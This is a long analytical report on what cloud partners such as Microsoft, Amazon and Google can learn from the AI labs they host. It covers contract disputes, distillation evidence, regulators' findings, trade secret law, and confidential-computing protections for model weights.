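OpenAI released an early version of its o1 reasoning model in September 2024. The video call reported in The Information, in which Suleyman pressed OpenAI to explain how o1 reasoned, was about a model already in use. Under the rule in the Semafor article, Microsoft had a right to the product. The companies disputed whether that right included documentation of how OpenAI had made it.

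The New York Times had reported a similar call in October 2024. According to Beebom's summary of that report, *Microsoft AI Chief Apparently Yelled at OpenAI Employees; Cracks Starting to Appear?* (2024), Suleyman shouted at an OpenAI employee because he thought the company was handing over new technology too slowly. The two newspapers' sources may have been describing the same call.

Some OpenAI employees, for their part, were offended that Microsoft engineers had downloaded important OpenAI software without following the agreed procedures. If both complaints were justified, Microsoft was getting too little of what it wanted through official channels and taking some of the rest without permission. In public, Sam Altman said only that OpenAI was "deeply grateful" for the partnership.

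Windows Central wrote that OpenAI refused the request for documentation, and there is no public sign that it later agreed. The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft explicit rights to confidential methods, which would have strengthened its position in a similar dispute.

By then Microsoft had less need for OpenAI to explain o1, because in January 2025 DeepSeek had published a detailed account of how it trained R1. Microsoft AI says it used a prompt from DeepSeek's paper to begin training MAI-Thinking-1 to reason, and it used a modified version of a training method that DeepSeek had also published. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 may have delayed Microsoft by only a few months, at least on the basic method.

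### The dispute over Windsurf

OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf, a coding company, in the spring of 2025 tested how far Microsoft's licence reached. Microsoft could point to the breadth of the contract, but OpenAI did not want to hand Windsurf's technology to Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot.

Microsoft and OpenAI were negotiating over OpenAI's restructuring at the same time. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering a "nuclear option" of accusing Microsoft of breaking antitrust law. Axios thought this could backfire by bringing OpenAI under closer government oversight. In a joint statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Discussed Accusing Microsoft of Anticompetitive Behavior*, the companies described the partnership as productive and said talks were continuing.

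OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf collapsed on July 11, partly because Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's technology, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Google, which competes with both OpenAI and Microsoft, then licensed the technology and hired Windsurf's leaders.

Windsurf's tools were already on sale, so a rule separating launched products from secret research would not have protected them. The only exclusion Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 was for consumer hardware. Unless the full contract deals with acquisitions, the same question could come up the next time OpenAI buys a company.

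### The dispute over Amazon's OpenAI service

In 2026, the argument was about which cloud companies could run OpenAI's models. On March 18, less than three weeks after Amazon and OpenAI announced their deal over the Frontier agent platform, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both companies. The FT's sources said the dispute was over whether Amazon could offer Frontier without violating Microsoft's right to require that access to OpenAI's models go through Azure (Reuters, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

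A Microsoft spokesperson said that Microsoft and OpenAI had recently confirmed Azure as the exclusive provider of "stateless OpenAI APIs" (Carey, 2026, *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*). Privately, Microsoft thought the Amazon deal might break the "spirit, if not the letter" of its contract, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership*, which cited the Financial Times.

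*Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Amazon and OpenAI said they were building a system that would work around the Microsoft contract. Their service would be "stateful", meaning it would remember what an agent had done earlier. Unnamed Microsoft executives reportedly considered this unworkable (Network World, *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test*, 2026).

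Language models are usually stateless, meaning they keep no memory of earlier requests. The software around the model saves the history and resends it with each new request, so a service with memory can consist of many separate requests to a stateless model. Microsoft could have argued that each request was a stateless call and belonged on Azure. Amazon and OpenAI could have answered that customers were buying the whole service and never used the stateless API themselves. Neither side has published its legal arguments, and no court has considered them.

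Microsoft never sued, and the April amendment removed the cause of the dispute. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, observed that the amendment seemed to approve what was already happening, since OpenAI had deals with both Amazon and Google. In October OpenAI brought its models to Google's cloud platform, which put them on all three of the largest US clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). More companies may now need to prepare for OpenAI's models before launch, and each could learn some of what Microsoft learned.

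### Where Microsoft's own models came from

Microsoft's in-house models date back to at least spring 2024. In May, Fortune (2024) relayed a report by The Information that Microsoft was preparing a very large model called MAI-1, with Suleyman in charge. A month later, Semafor could not confirm that Microsoft was developing anything close to the scale of GPT-4.

*Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the OpenAI contract limited what Suleyman's team could do until the companies revised it in October 2025. But his team had already made progress by then. eWeek's *Will Microsoft's Hush-Hush AI Moves Turn OpenAI Into a Rival?* relayed another report by The Information that the team had trained models nearly as good as OpenAI's best, including o1. Microsoft released its first fully in-house models in August 2025 and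 MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026.

Some of these accounts are hard to reconcile. Microsoft AI calls MAI-Thinking-1 its first in-house reasoning model, so the earlier models that reportedly rivalled o1 were either experiments it doesn't count or weaker than the report suggested. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft "got here in six months", but the technical paper describes several earlier generations, and MAI-1 was first reported two years earlier. He may have been counting from when the new contract gave his team more freedom.

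### The evidence on distillation

Suleyman said on stage in June 2026 that Microsoft had trained MAI-Thinking-1 "with absolutely zero distillation", as Gizmodo's *Microsoft Targets Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* reported. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) makes a narrower claim, which is accurate: "We don't distill from other labs." Microsoft did distill from its own models. It trained three specialist models, one for science, one for coding and one for helpfulness and safety, and then trained a single model on their answers.

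The technical paper supports the narrower claim in some detail. According to Microsoft AI, the first 30 trillion training tokens came from web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code, with no text that the team had generated with language models. A later phase used a selection from the same material. The model had not been trained on written-out reasoning from any other model when it began learning to reason. The paper also gives the size of each test model, the proportions of the training data and many of the settings. Inventing all this consistently would be difficult, though Microsoft is still describing its own work.

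Other companies' models could have influenced MAI-Thinking-1 in ways that most people would not call distillation. Code made up 55% of the first 30 trillion tokens, and some of the public code dated from as late as June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants. The team tried to remove AI-generated material but does not claim to have found it all. Some code written by OpenAI's models very probably remained, as it would in any recent collection of public code.

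Microsoft also used AI judges to grade many of the model's answers during training. Their grades affect the weights, because training makes highly graded answers more likely. The paper's sections on reward design do not identify the judges. If any of them came from another lab, that lab's model helped shape MAI-Thinking-1, even though MAI-Thinking-1 never copied its text.

The one visible link between MAI-Thinking-1 and OpenAI is o200k_base, the tokenizer that divides its text into tokens, which OpenAI made and published. Microsoft's own tokenizers had done somewhat better in tests, but the team kept OpenAI's because it fitted Microsoft's existing tools. Anyone may use o200k_base, so its use is no sign of a leaked secret. But it gives MAI-Thinking-1 the same vocabulary as some OpenAI models. A company with access to both could compare their probabilities token by token, which would make distillation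 easier. Microsoft therefore had an unusually good opportunity to distil, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The model card adds very little and is evidently not a careful record of how Microsoft made the model. In it, Microsoft AI describes the model as "built from scratch" and does not mention distillation. The entry under "public data summary" is that the provider has not supplied the information, although the provider is Microsoft. The card also gives a single training data cutoff of July 2025, while the technical paper gives four cutoffs for different sources, from June 2025 to March 2026.

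### How an outsider could check

Microsoft's training system allows a strong test of what data went into a run. According to Microsoft AI, two pretraining runs with the same hardware, software and settings produce bit-for-bit identical weights. An auditor could start from a saved checkpoint, repeat part of the run with the data that Microsoft says it used, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. An exact match would make it practically certain that no other data had gone into that part of the run.

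The first 30 trillion tokens took about 224,000 steps of 134 million tokens each. Repeating 1,000 randomly chosen steps would take less than half a percent of the original computation, though the auditor would need the same kind of cluster. This test would not work for the later reinforcement learning, because the order of events there depends on how quickly different machines finish. The auditor would have to inspect the saved attempts and grades instead. There is no public sign that Microsoft has offered anyone such an audit.

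Even a perfect match would not show whether Microsoft had used OpenAI's know-how, because know-how affects which data and settings a team chooses. Evidence of its use would have to come from records of how the team made those choices, and most of that evidence would be ambiguous.

| Possible evidence | Why it would suggest borrowed know-how | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same people read OpenAI's confidential files and chose settings for Microsoft's models | They had the knowledge and a use for it | They may have relied only on their own tests |
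| The team adopted an unusual design without testing alternatives | Someone may already have known that it worked | Engineers often follow published work or habit |
| The two companies' code shares an arbitrary number or an uncorrected mistake | Two teams are unlikely to make the same odd choice | Both may have copied the same public code |
| Progress speeds up soon after a technical meeting with OpenAI | The meeting may have supplied the answer | New chips or new staff may have arrived at the same time |

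Microsoft should have good records to check, because the team says it tests each proposed change to the model's design on a series of increasingly large models before adopting it. A change without such tests would need explaining. The team's mistakes are also useful evidence. The expensive failure with the science-heavy data suggests that nobody had warned the team about this problem, though OpenAI may not have known about it either.

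But an engineer who remembered something from OpenAI could still run the tests and just suggest trying the right idea first. The records would show an ordinary experiment that went well. The published sources for the model's design leave the same doubt. Most of its main components come from papers by Google, DeepSeek, Nvidia and others, so Microsoft did not need OpenAI's secrets to know about them. But a hint about which published ideas work best at a large scale would be valuable, and it would not appear in a list of references.

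### How far a lab can hold back

The boundary is sometimes stronger than these cases suggest. A lab decides when to deliver a model and what to document about it. It can also limit access to named employees and log what they open. OpenAI evidently had such procedures, since its staff complained that Microsoft's engineers had ignored them. The dispute over o1 is the best evidence that withholding information can work. Metz and colleagues reported that OpenAI was asking Microsoft for more money and computing power in 2024, yet it apparently still refused to hand over the documentation.

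A partner that oversteps also puts its own supply of models at risk. In July 2026 Microsoft had begun to use MAI models for some features of its apps, but OpenAI and Anthropic models still handled most of the traffic in its Copilot assistants (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). A lab that no longer trusted Microsoft could share less before each launch and give other clouds more attention. OpenAI has been freer to do this since April, though its products still normally launch first on Azure.

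But the lab also depends on its partner. OpenAI warned investors, in a document quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft could be OpenAI's biggest partner and most substantial IPO risk*, that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and that losing its support could harm the business. An OpenAI spokesman called this a standard legal disclosure. A lab in this position can more easily refuse to share a set of documents than refuse to tell its partner what kind of data centre it needs.

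Distillation is limited because the student model needs an existing teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that distillation can spread the abilities of closed models more quickly but cannot directly advance the best models. A partner that relied on it would tend to stay behind the lab. Know-how doesn't have this limit, because a partner with better chips or more data might develop a borrowed idea further than the lab had.

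Microsoft's results up to June 2026 suggest that seeing OpenAI's technology did not let it quickly match the leading models. Two years after the first report of MAI-1, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 53% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult coding tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 59.1%, according to Gizmodo. This is weak evidence about what Microsoft learned, because MAI-Thinking-1 was a medium-sized model and the contract had restricted the team's work for much of that time. By November, Microsoft was advertising a model that came within 2% of a much newer OpenAI model on coding. No public information shows how much of that improvement, if any, came from what its engineers had seen at OpenAI.

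## What have regulators found, and what does the law require?

Outsiders can rarely tell what a partner has learned from a lab, but competition authorities can order companies to hand over their contracts and internal documents. The FTC and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) have both done this to study competition, so they recorded what partners could see mainly as a by-product.

### What the FTC could demand

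The FTC's study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. By January 2025, the publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require companies to answer questions and produce documents even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law.

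The FTC asked for every agreement between the partners, including side letters, and each company's reasons for the deal. It asked for evidence of regular meetings and of any influence over the partner's launches, prices and hiring. It also requested senior managers' papers on exclusivity and privileged access since January 2022, their analyses of how the deals would affect competition, and anything the companies had given other governments on these subjects.

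Because staff anonymised the published report, most of its findings refer only to "at least one" partnership.

### What the cloud companies received

According to FTC staff, "multiple" partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, a term that covers models, training methods and source code. The study included only three partnerships, two of them with Anthropic, so at least one of Anthropic's partners must have had such access by September 2024.

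This doesn't prove that Amazon or Google could read Claude's weights, since "some" core technology might mean little more than a copy of the model to run in the cloud. But staff also found documents describing direct access to the specifications of cutting-edge models and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them, which is more than a company would need just to resell a model.

At least one partnership let the companies exchange employees, who could spend most of their working time with the other company. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. Another document described an interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on faster inference, fine-tuning, model training and new architectures. The trial evidence that Microsoft could place staff inside OpenAI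 is consistent with such an exchange, but the FTC did not name the companies.

At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, expecting this to speed up its work. It isn't clear from the report whether the company carried out its plan or what its contract allowed. An ordinary Bedrock customer would need Anthropic's approval to train a competing model on Claude's answers.

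Cloud companies also learned about the labs' business. At least one could see how many customers used its partner's own API, and one received weekly revenue figures. Another called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what AI infrastructure would need over the next several years. A cloud company that sells many labs' models can see which ones its customers prefer, including models from labs it has no partnership with.

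In at least one deal, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. Such a rule normally gives the partner's engineers an early view of the model, but no right to the weights.

### How far to trust the FTC report

FTC staff described their report as "not a formal legal or economic analysis of the partnerships or markets". They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They relied on a narrow set of documents from the five companies and did not gather evidence from rival labs or other cloud companies, which they would have needed to judge the effect on competition.

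The FTC's two Republican commissioners objected to Section 5 of the staff report, which discusses what the partnerships might lead to. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication but considered the section speculative, and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed, and suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech in consumer products.

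The objection is a fair one about the predictions in Section 5, but that section also quotes the companies' own documents. One cloud company wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it might miss the chance to develop the intellectual property it needed. It expected a partnership to teach it the "art" of refining such models more quickly. This is direct evidence that at least one company wanted know-how from its partner, but not that it received any.

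Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in a press release that the partnerships could "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". Ferguson replaced her as chair three days after the staff report came out. The report ended with a list of areas to watch, and staff did not announce a follow-up study or legal action.

### The UK decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA can review a partnership as a merger if one company gains at least "material influence" over the other's commercial policy. It can also review a partnership when a company moves from material influence to "de facto control", which means it can determine that policy.

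The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft acknowledged having had material influence since 2019. OpenAI first denied that Microsoft had any, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its position.

The CMA had no power to act because it was too late to review the influence Microsoft had gained over OpenAI in 2019, and Microsoft had not gained control since then. It stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that officials gathered evidence for 15 months before the formal inquiry, which lasted one day.

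The decision also confirms that the 2023 contract required OpenAI to disclose certain information to Microsoft, but the CMA redacted the details at the companies' request. That contract was in force during the dispute over o1, so Microsoft had some contractual right to information at the time. The public can't tell whether that right covered an explanation of how o1 reasoned.

According to the CMA, the licence excluded certain intellectual property, "including in relation to" AGI. The word "including" suggests at least one other exclusion, which the published text doesn't identify. OpenAI also decided for itself which models to develop and what research to pursue.

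### Microsoft's seat in OpenAI's boardroom

The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, but Microsoft never did so. The two companies did share a director, Reid Hoffman, for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He owed each company a duty of confidentiality.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the announcement. In December, after Altman returned, Microsoft gained a board observer seat. An observer can normally attend meetings and read board papers but cannot vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

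No public source shows what Microsoft's observer saw. Boards mostly discuss budgets, strategy and major launches, so the observer probably learned more about OpenAI's plans than about how its models work. A company spokesperson, cited by FTC staff, said that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI even after giving up its observer seat.

### The UK decisions on Anthropic's partners

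Amazon has a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Amazon told the CMA that its developers would use the models through Bedrock. Developers could do this without seeing the weights, so the licence doesn't show that Amazon may inspect Claude's weights.

Amazon also has the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. If Anthropic might come under new control, it has to notify Amazon first, so that Amazon can make a counteroffer. The CMA blacked out this second right in its full decision but printed it in its *Summary of phase 1 decision*.

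The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold, and the CMA found no UK market in which the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of the goods or services.

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seats, and its consultation rights were similar to those of some other investors. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact between them, but it was "predominantly of a technical nature" and concerned computing power and the sale of Claude on Google's cloud.

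The CMA found this reassuring because engineers who discuss chips do not usually set Anthropic's prices or strategy. But a partner's staff can also pick up know-how through technical contact. A merger authority can therefore clear a partnership without finding out how much the partner is learning about the lab's models.

### What the EU requires a lab to share

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum for what a model provider must tell companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems, whether or not they are investors or special partners. Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider's documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

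The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the items the documentation must contain. The table groups them by subject and compares them with what some commercial partners receive.

| Subject | Minimum under Annex XII | What a close partner may also get |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and terms | Intended tasks, the types of AI system that can use the model, the acceptable use policy and the licence | Negotiated rights to adapt or resell the model |
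| Release | Release date and methods of distribution | Notice before the launch |
| Integration | How the model works with outside hardware and software, relevant software versions, and the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed | Inference code and help from the lab's engineers |
| Design | Architecture and number of parameters | Weights |
| Inputs and outputs | Type, format and maximum size | Output probabilities or internal activity |
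| Data | Type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider curated them, where applicable | Confidential training methods |

Microsoft's October 2025 terms came closest to the last column because they covered OpenAI's weights, inference code and confidential methods. Annex XII does not require a lab to share any of these, and it gives a company no claim to models the lab has not put on the market.

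The list surprisingly includes a model's architecture and parameter count, which labs often treat as secrets. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the duty applies "without prejudice to" the protection of trade secrets. A lab could therefore argue that a general description of its architecture is enough, though a customer could answer that the same provision makes Annex XII the minimum. Neither Article 53 nor Annex XII specifies how precise the description must be.

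Regulators are entitled to more information than customers. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask for documentation of the training and testing process and the results of the provider's evaluations, which they must keep confidential. The public gets a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the documentation for customers or regulators unless the model poses what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk.

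These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. So in December 2026, the minimum applies in full to newer models. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine model providers from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a later package of amendments to the Act, made no marked change to Article 53 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026. The Commission can amend Annex XII as technology develops, without a new law.

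### When shared information is still a trade secret

A lab that shares more than the minimum relies on its contract and on trade secret law to control how the partner uses the information. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, apply similar tests. The information must be secret and valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it.

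Sharing a secret with a partner doesn't end this protection if the partner has agreed to keep it confidential. Reasonable measures might include limiting access to named employees and logging what they download. In 2024, OpenAI staff complained about downloads by Microsoft engineers. If OpenAI had done nothing about them, a defendant could have argued that it had failed to protect its secrets adequately. A single lapse probably wouldn't end the legal protection, because the law doesn't require perfect security.

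Publication ends trade secret protection, even if someone other than the owner publishes. When DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, any part of OpenAI's method for o1 that matched the description became public knowledge, and OpenAI could no longer claim that part as a trade secret.

US law also allows companies to discover a secret independently or by reverse engineering, which means studying a product they obtained lawfully. A customer that learns about a model from its answers may not have stolen a trade secret. This is one reason labs forbid customers by contract from reverse-engineering their models or using them to train rival models.

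### Proving that a partner used a secret

To win a lawsuit, the lab must prove that the other company acquired, disclosed or used its secret without permission. A partner has usually received the information lawfully, so the dispute is likely to be about use. In a US civil case, the lab must show that improper use was more likely than not, which is difficult when most of the evidence also has an innocent explanation.

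Waymo's lawsuit against Uber over self-driving car technology shows how hard it can be to prove that a company used another's secrets. Waymo accused a former engineer of downloading more than 14,000 confidential files before leaving to found a company that Uber then bought. The download left electronic records, but Uber denied that it had used Waymo's secrets in its cars. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, and Waymo received Uber shares worth about $245 million. A lab would find misuse harder to prove if a partner's engineer had only read a document and remembered it.

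Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can restrict someone's new employment only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse information, not merely because of what the person knows. This limits what a lab can do when a partner hires its researchers, unless the lab has other rights under the researchers' contracts or state law.

### Residuals clauses

A residuals clause lets the staff of a company that has received confidential information use what they remember of it. It usually covers only what they remember without the help of notes or copied files. Many versions exclude anything a person memorised on purpose, and many make clear that the clause grants no licence to patents or copyrights.

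Suppose a lab shows a partner's engineer a memo recommending a code-heavy mixture of training data, and the engineer later joins the partner's own model team. Sending the team a copy of the memo would breach the contract, even if it had a residuals clause. Recommending the mixture from memory would normally be a breach too if there were no such clause, but the lab would have difficulty proving it. A residuals clause would let the engineer recommend the mixture openly, and the lab would have no trade secret claim because it had agreed to this use in advance.

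A large company has good reasons to ask for such a clause. It cannot make its engineers forget what they learned while working with a lab, and any idea they have afterward could lead to a lawsuit. Without the clause, the company might have to keep its best researchers out of the partnership, which would slow the joint work.

The lab has more to lose, because it gives up its rights over any lesson short enough to remember. A broad clause could also weaken the lab's case against other companies. They might argue that it did not take reasonable measures to protect its methods if it let a partner use them freely. As a compromise, the contract could exclude training methods from the clause, or temporarily bar engineers who have seen them from working on rival models.

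The companies' announcements and the CMA's decisions do not mention residuals clauses, so it is unknown whether any of the main deals include one. If Microsoft's contract has a residuals clause that lets its engineers use what they remember, Microsoft could argue that a model based on remembered ideas falls outside the compute thresholds in the October 2025 terms.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

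Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026, and had to publish some of its contracts. Rijo (2026) reviewed the 33 exhibits for the marketing news site PPC Land in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The exhibits include five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Google and the chip company Broadcom, as well as a chip lease, a credit agreement, two office leases and several documents on pay and governance.

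Rijo's list covers 32 of the 33 exhibits, none of which is a model licence or a cloud distribution agreement. However, the CMA cites a March 2024 "Strategic Alliance Agreement" under which Google sells access to Claude, and it found that Amazon has a model licence. US rules generally let a company leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends heavily on them. Anthropic may have put these agreements in that category, so their absence is not evidence of how much access they give.

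The contracts that Anthropic did file are mostly about money and chips. Amazon has capped its stake at 12%, for example, and Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. According to Rijo, Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements, including the revenue targets, the price of Google's and Broadcom's chips and the amounts of computing capacity linked to Amazon's money. US rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and that is not material to investors.

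The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe the company's strategic business partners only as shareholders who are the main holders of its Class N stock. This stock generally has no votes but converts into voting stock if the partners sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. The cover pages do not mention whether any partner holds the weights of Anthropic's models.

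## Can technical and organisational barriers keep a partner out?

A contract can forbid a host to read a lab's model, but the model runs on the host's machines, and a chip needs the actual values of the weights to compute an answer. There are ways to calculate with encrypted numbers, but they are still too slow and immature for AI inference, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic. The weights must therefore exist in readable form somewhere inside a machine the host owns.

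### How Amazon Bedrock separates the companies

AWS's *Data protection* describes how Bedrock handles other companies' models. In each region where AWS offers Bedrock, the Bedrock service team owns and runs one "Model Deployment Account" for each model provider. After a provider such as Anthropic delivers a model to AWS, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" (a complete, separate copy) of the provider's inference and training software in these accounts. The provider cannot enter the accounts, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers.

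The Bedrock team therefore holds code as well as weights, which gives it a high level of access. AWS does not define "training software", but the term probably means the code for customers' fine-tuning, since Bedrock does not need the code that trained the model from scratch.

This design protects AWS's customers from the model's maker, but AWS has loosened that protection for some models. At one point, some models were available only to customers who let Bedrock keep their data and share it with the provider, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had broken its promise of neutrality when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. AWS now labels the sharing option "legacy" in the documentation for its European cloud. Another option, which some models require, lets AWS staff review the content instead.

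AWS has published much less about what protects the weights from AWS. In December 2025, it wrote in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* that the design of Mantle, a newer inference engine for Bedrock, removes "any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data", meaning prompts and answers. A machine that hides these from operators while a model is running would normally hide the weights too, because both are in the same memory. But someone also has to receive, store and load the weights, and prompts do not go through those steps.

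AWS's virtual machines are also protected by the Nitro System, which is designed to keep AWS operators out of a customer's machine. AWS guarantees this in its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed the design. On Bedrock, however, the Bedrock team owns the deployment account, so it is effectively the customer. Nitro should keep other Amazon staff out of the account, but it would not by itself keep out the team that runs it. If Anthropic rents machines from AWS for the Claude Platform, Anthropic is the customer there and the guarantee covers Anthropic. This is an inference from the published design, and AWS may have other controls that it has not described.

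### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to keep out even the owner of the machine. It depends on a sealed area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the operating system cannot read. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a model starts up as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted files in the host's storage.
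2. The host starts a loading program inside the sealed area. The program contains no secrets, so both companies can read its source code.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the sealed area and signs a report that contains it. The report also includes a new public key that the program has just created.
4. The lab's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version the lab approved. If they match, the server uses the new public key to encrypt the key to the weights, and sends it back.
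5. The program recovers the key and decrypts the weights. It encrypts them again for the journey to the AI chip, which decrypts them in a sealed area of its own and begins to answer requests.

The host's network carries the messages in step 4, but only the program in the sealed area has the private key needed to decrypt them. The hardware also disables debugging tools in that area, so the host's engineers cannot pause the model and look at its memory.

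The lab must also be sure that the program matches the source code it read. If only the host compiled the program, the host could add a hidden function that leaked the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that each company compile the same source separately and check that the results are identical.

The arrangement fails if the host controls the key to the weights. A lab may use the host's key service for convenience, but the host could then bypass the access rules and decrypt the files itself. Similarly, Bedrock customers who adapt a model can encrypt the adapted model with a key they manage, but AWS requires them to let Bedrock use that key.

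The lab also has to trust whoever made the hardware that signs the report. Amazon designs both Nitro and its Trainium chips, and Google designs its TPUs. A lab that relied on a report signed by their hardware would be trusting the company it wanted to keep out. Chips from a third company, such as Nvidia, avoid part of this problem.

Google itself needs protection from the host when it puts Gemini in a customer's building. In April 2025 it announced that it would offer Gemini this way through Google Distributed Cloud, on Nvidia machines with confidential computing. Some of these installations have no internet connection, so the key check in step 4 has to happen without a live link to Google.

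### The cost and the known weaknesses

Confidential computing seems to slow a model very little, at least on one chip. Phala Network, a company that sells the technology, tested Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 and found that most language-model queries took less than 7% longer. Large models barely slowed, because most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the chip. But a frontier model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between chips out of their design. The single-chip figure may therefore understate the slowdown for a frontier model.

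Physical attacks are the most worrying weakness, because the host owns the building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and in some cases recovered the secret keys that Intel hardware uses to sign its reports. Anyone with such a signing key can forge the report in step 3, and the lab's server would then send the key for the weights to an unprotected program. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their products are meant to withstand.

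To save money, some systems run only part of the calculation in a sealed area and disguise the data they send to an ordinary AI chip. According to ConfideAI, researchers at Rutgers University showed in February 2026 that simple algebra can undo one common disguise and expose the weights. ConfideAI sells a competing design, so it had a reason to publicise the result. The attack does not affect systems that also seal the AI chip.

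Carelessness by the lab can also expose the weights. If the lab replaces a flawed loading program but its key server still accepts the old version's fingerprint, the host could start the old version, exploit the flaw and read the weights. A host could also keep the encrypted files for years, hoping that someone finds a way to decrypt them.

### How far labs use it

Nobody has publicly confirmed that any lab protects its frontier models this way in the large commercial clouds. In June 2025 Anthropic was still "researching and building" the technology, according to its announcement *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) described the joint paper as a step towards future systems. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a system by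 mid-2027.

One obstacle to sealing the weights with confidential computing is that Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips. Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack post by elsiejang1, compared the chips. Sealing only the Nvidia machines would leave readable copies of the same weights elsewhere.

Labs also use a simpler technical barrier, a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a 2.4-terabyte model would take about 28 days to copy, which gives the lab time to notice. The limit works well against an outside intruder but less well against a host that controls the network and can connect a drive directly to the machines.

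### Staff lists, separate teams and logs

Organisational barriers restrict what people can access. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access should have to give a colleague a business reason, and should then get it only for a limited time. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to divide its staff into clearance levels, give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and plant fake weights to catch intruders.

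These rules apply to Anthropic's own staff, and a host has to adopt similar ones for the lab to be safe. The table shows what the usual measures can do at a host.

| Measure | What it prevents or detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A list of named staff who may open the model's files | Access by anyone else; it also gives an investigator a short list of people to question | What the people on the list tell their colleagues |
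| Separate teams for hosting and for the host's own models | Routine sharing of documents and meetings | Managers who oversee both teams, and staff who move between them |
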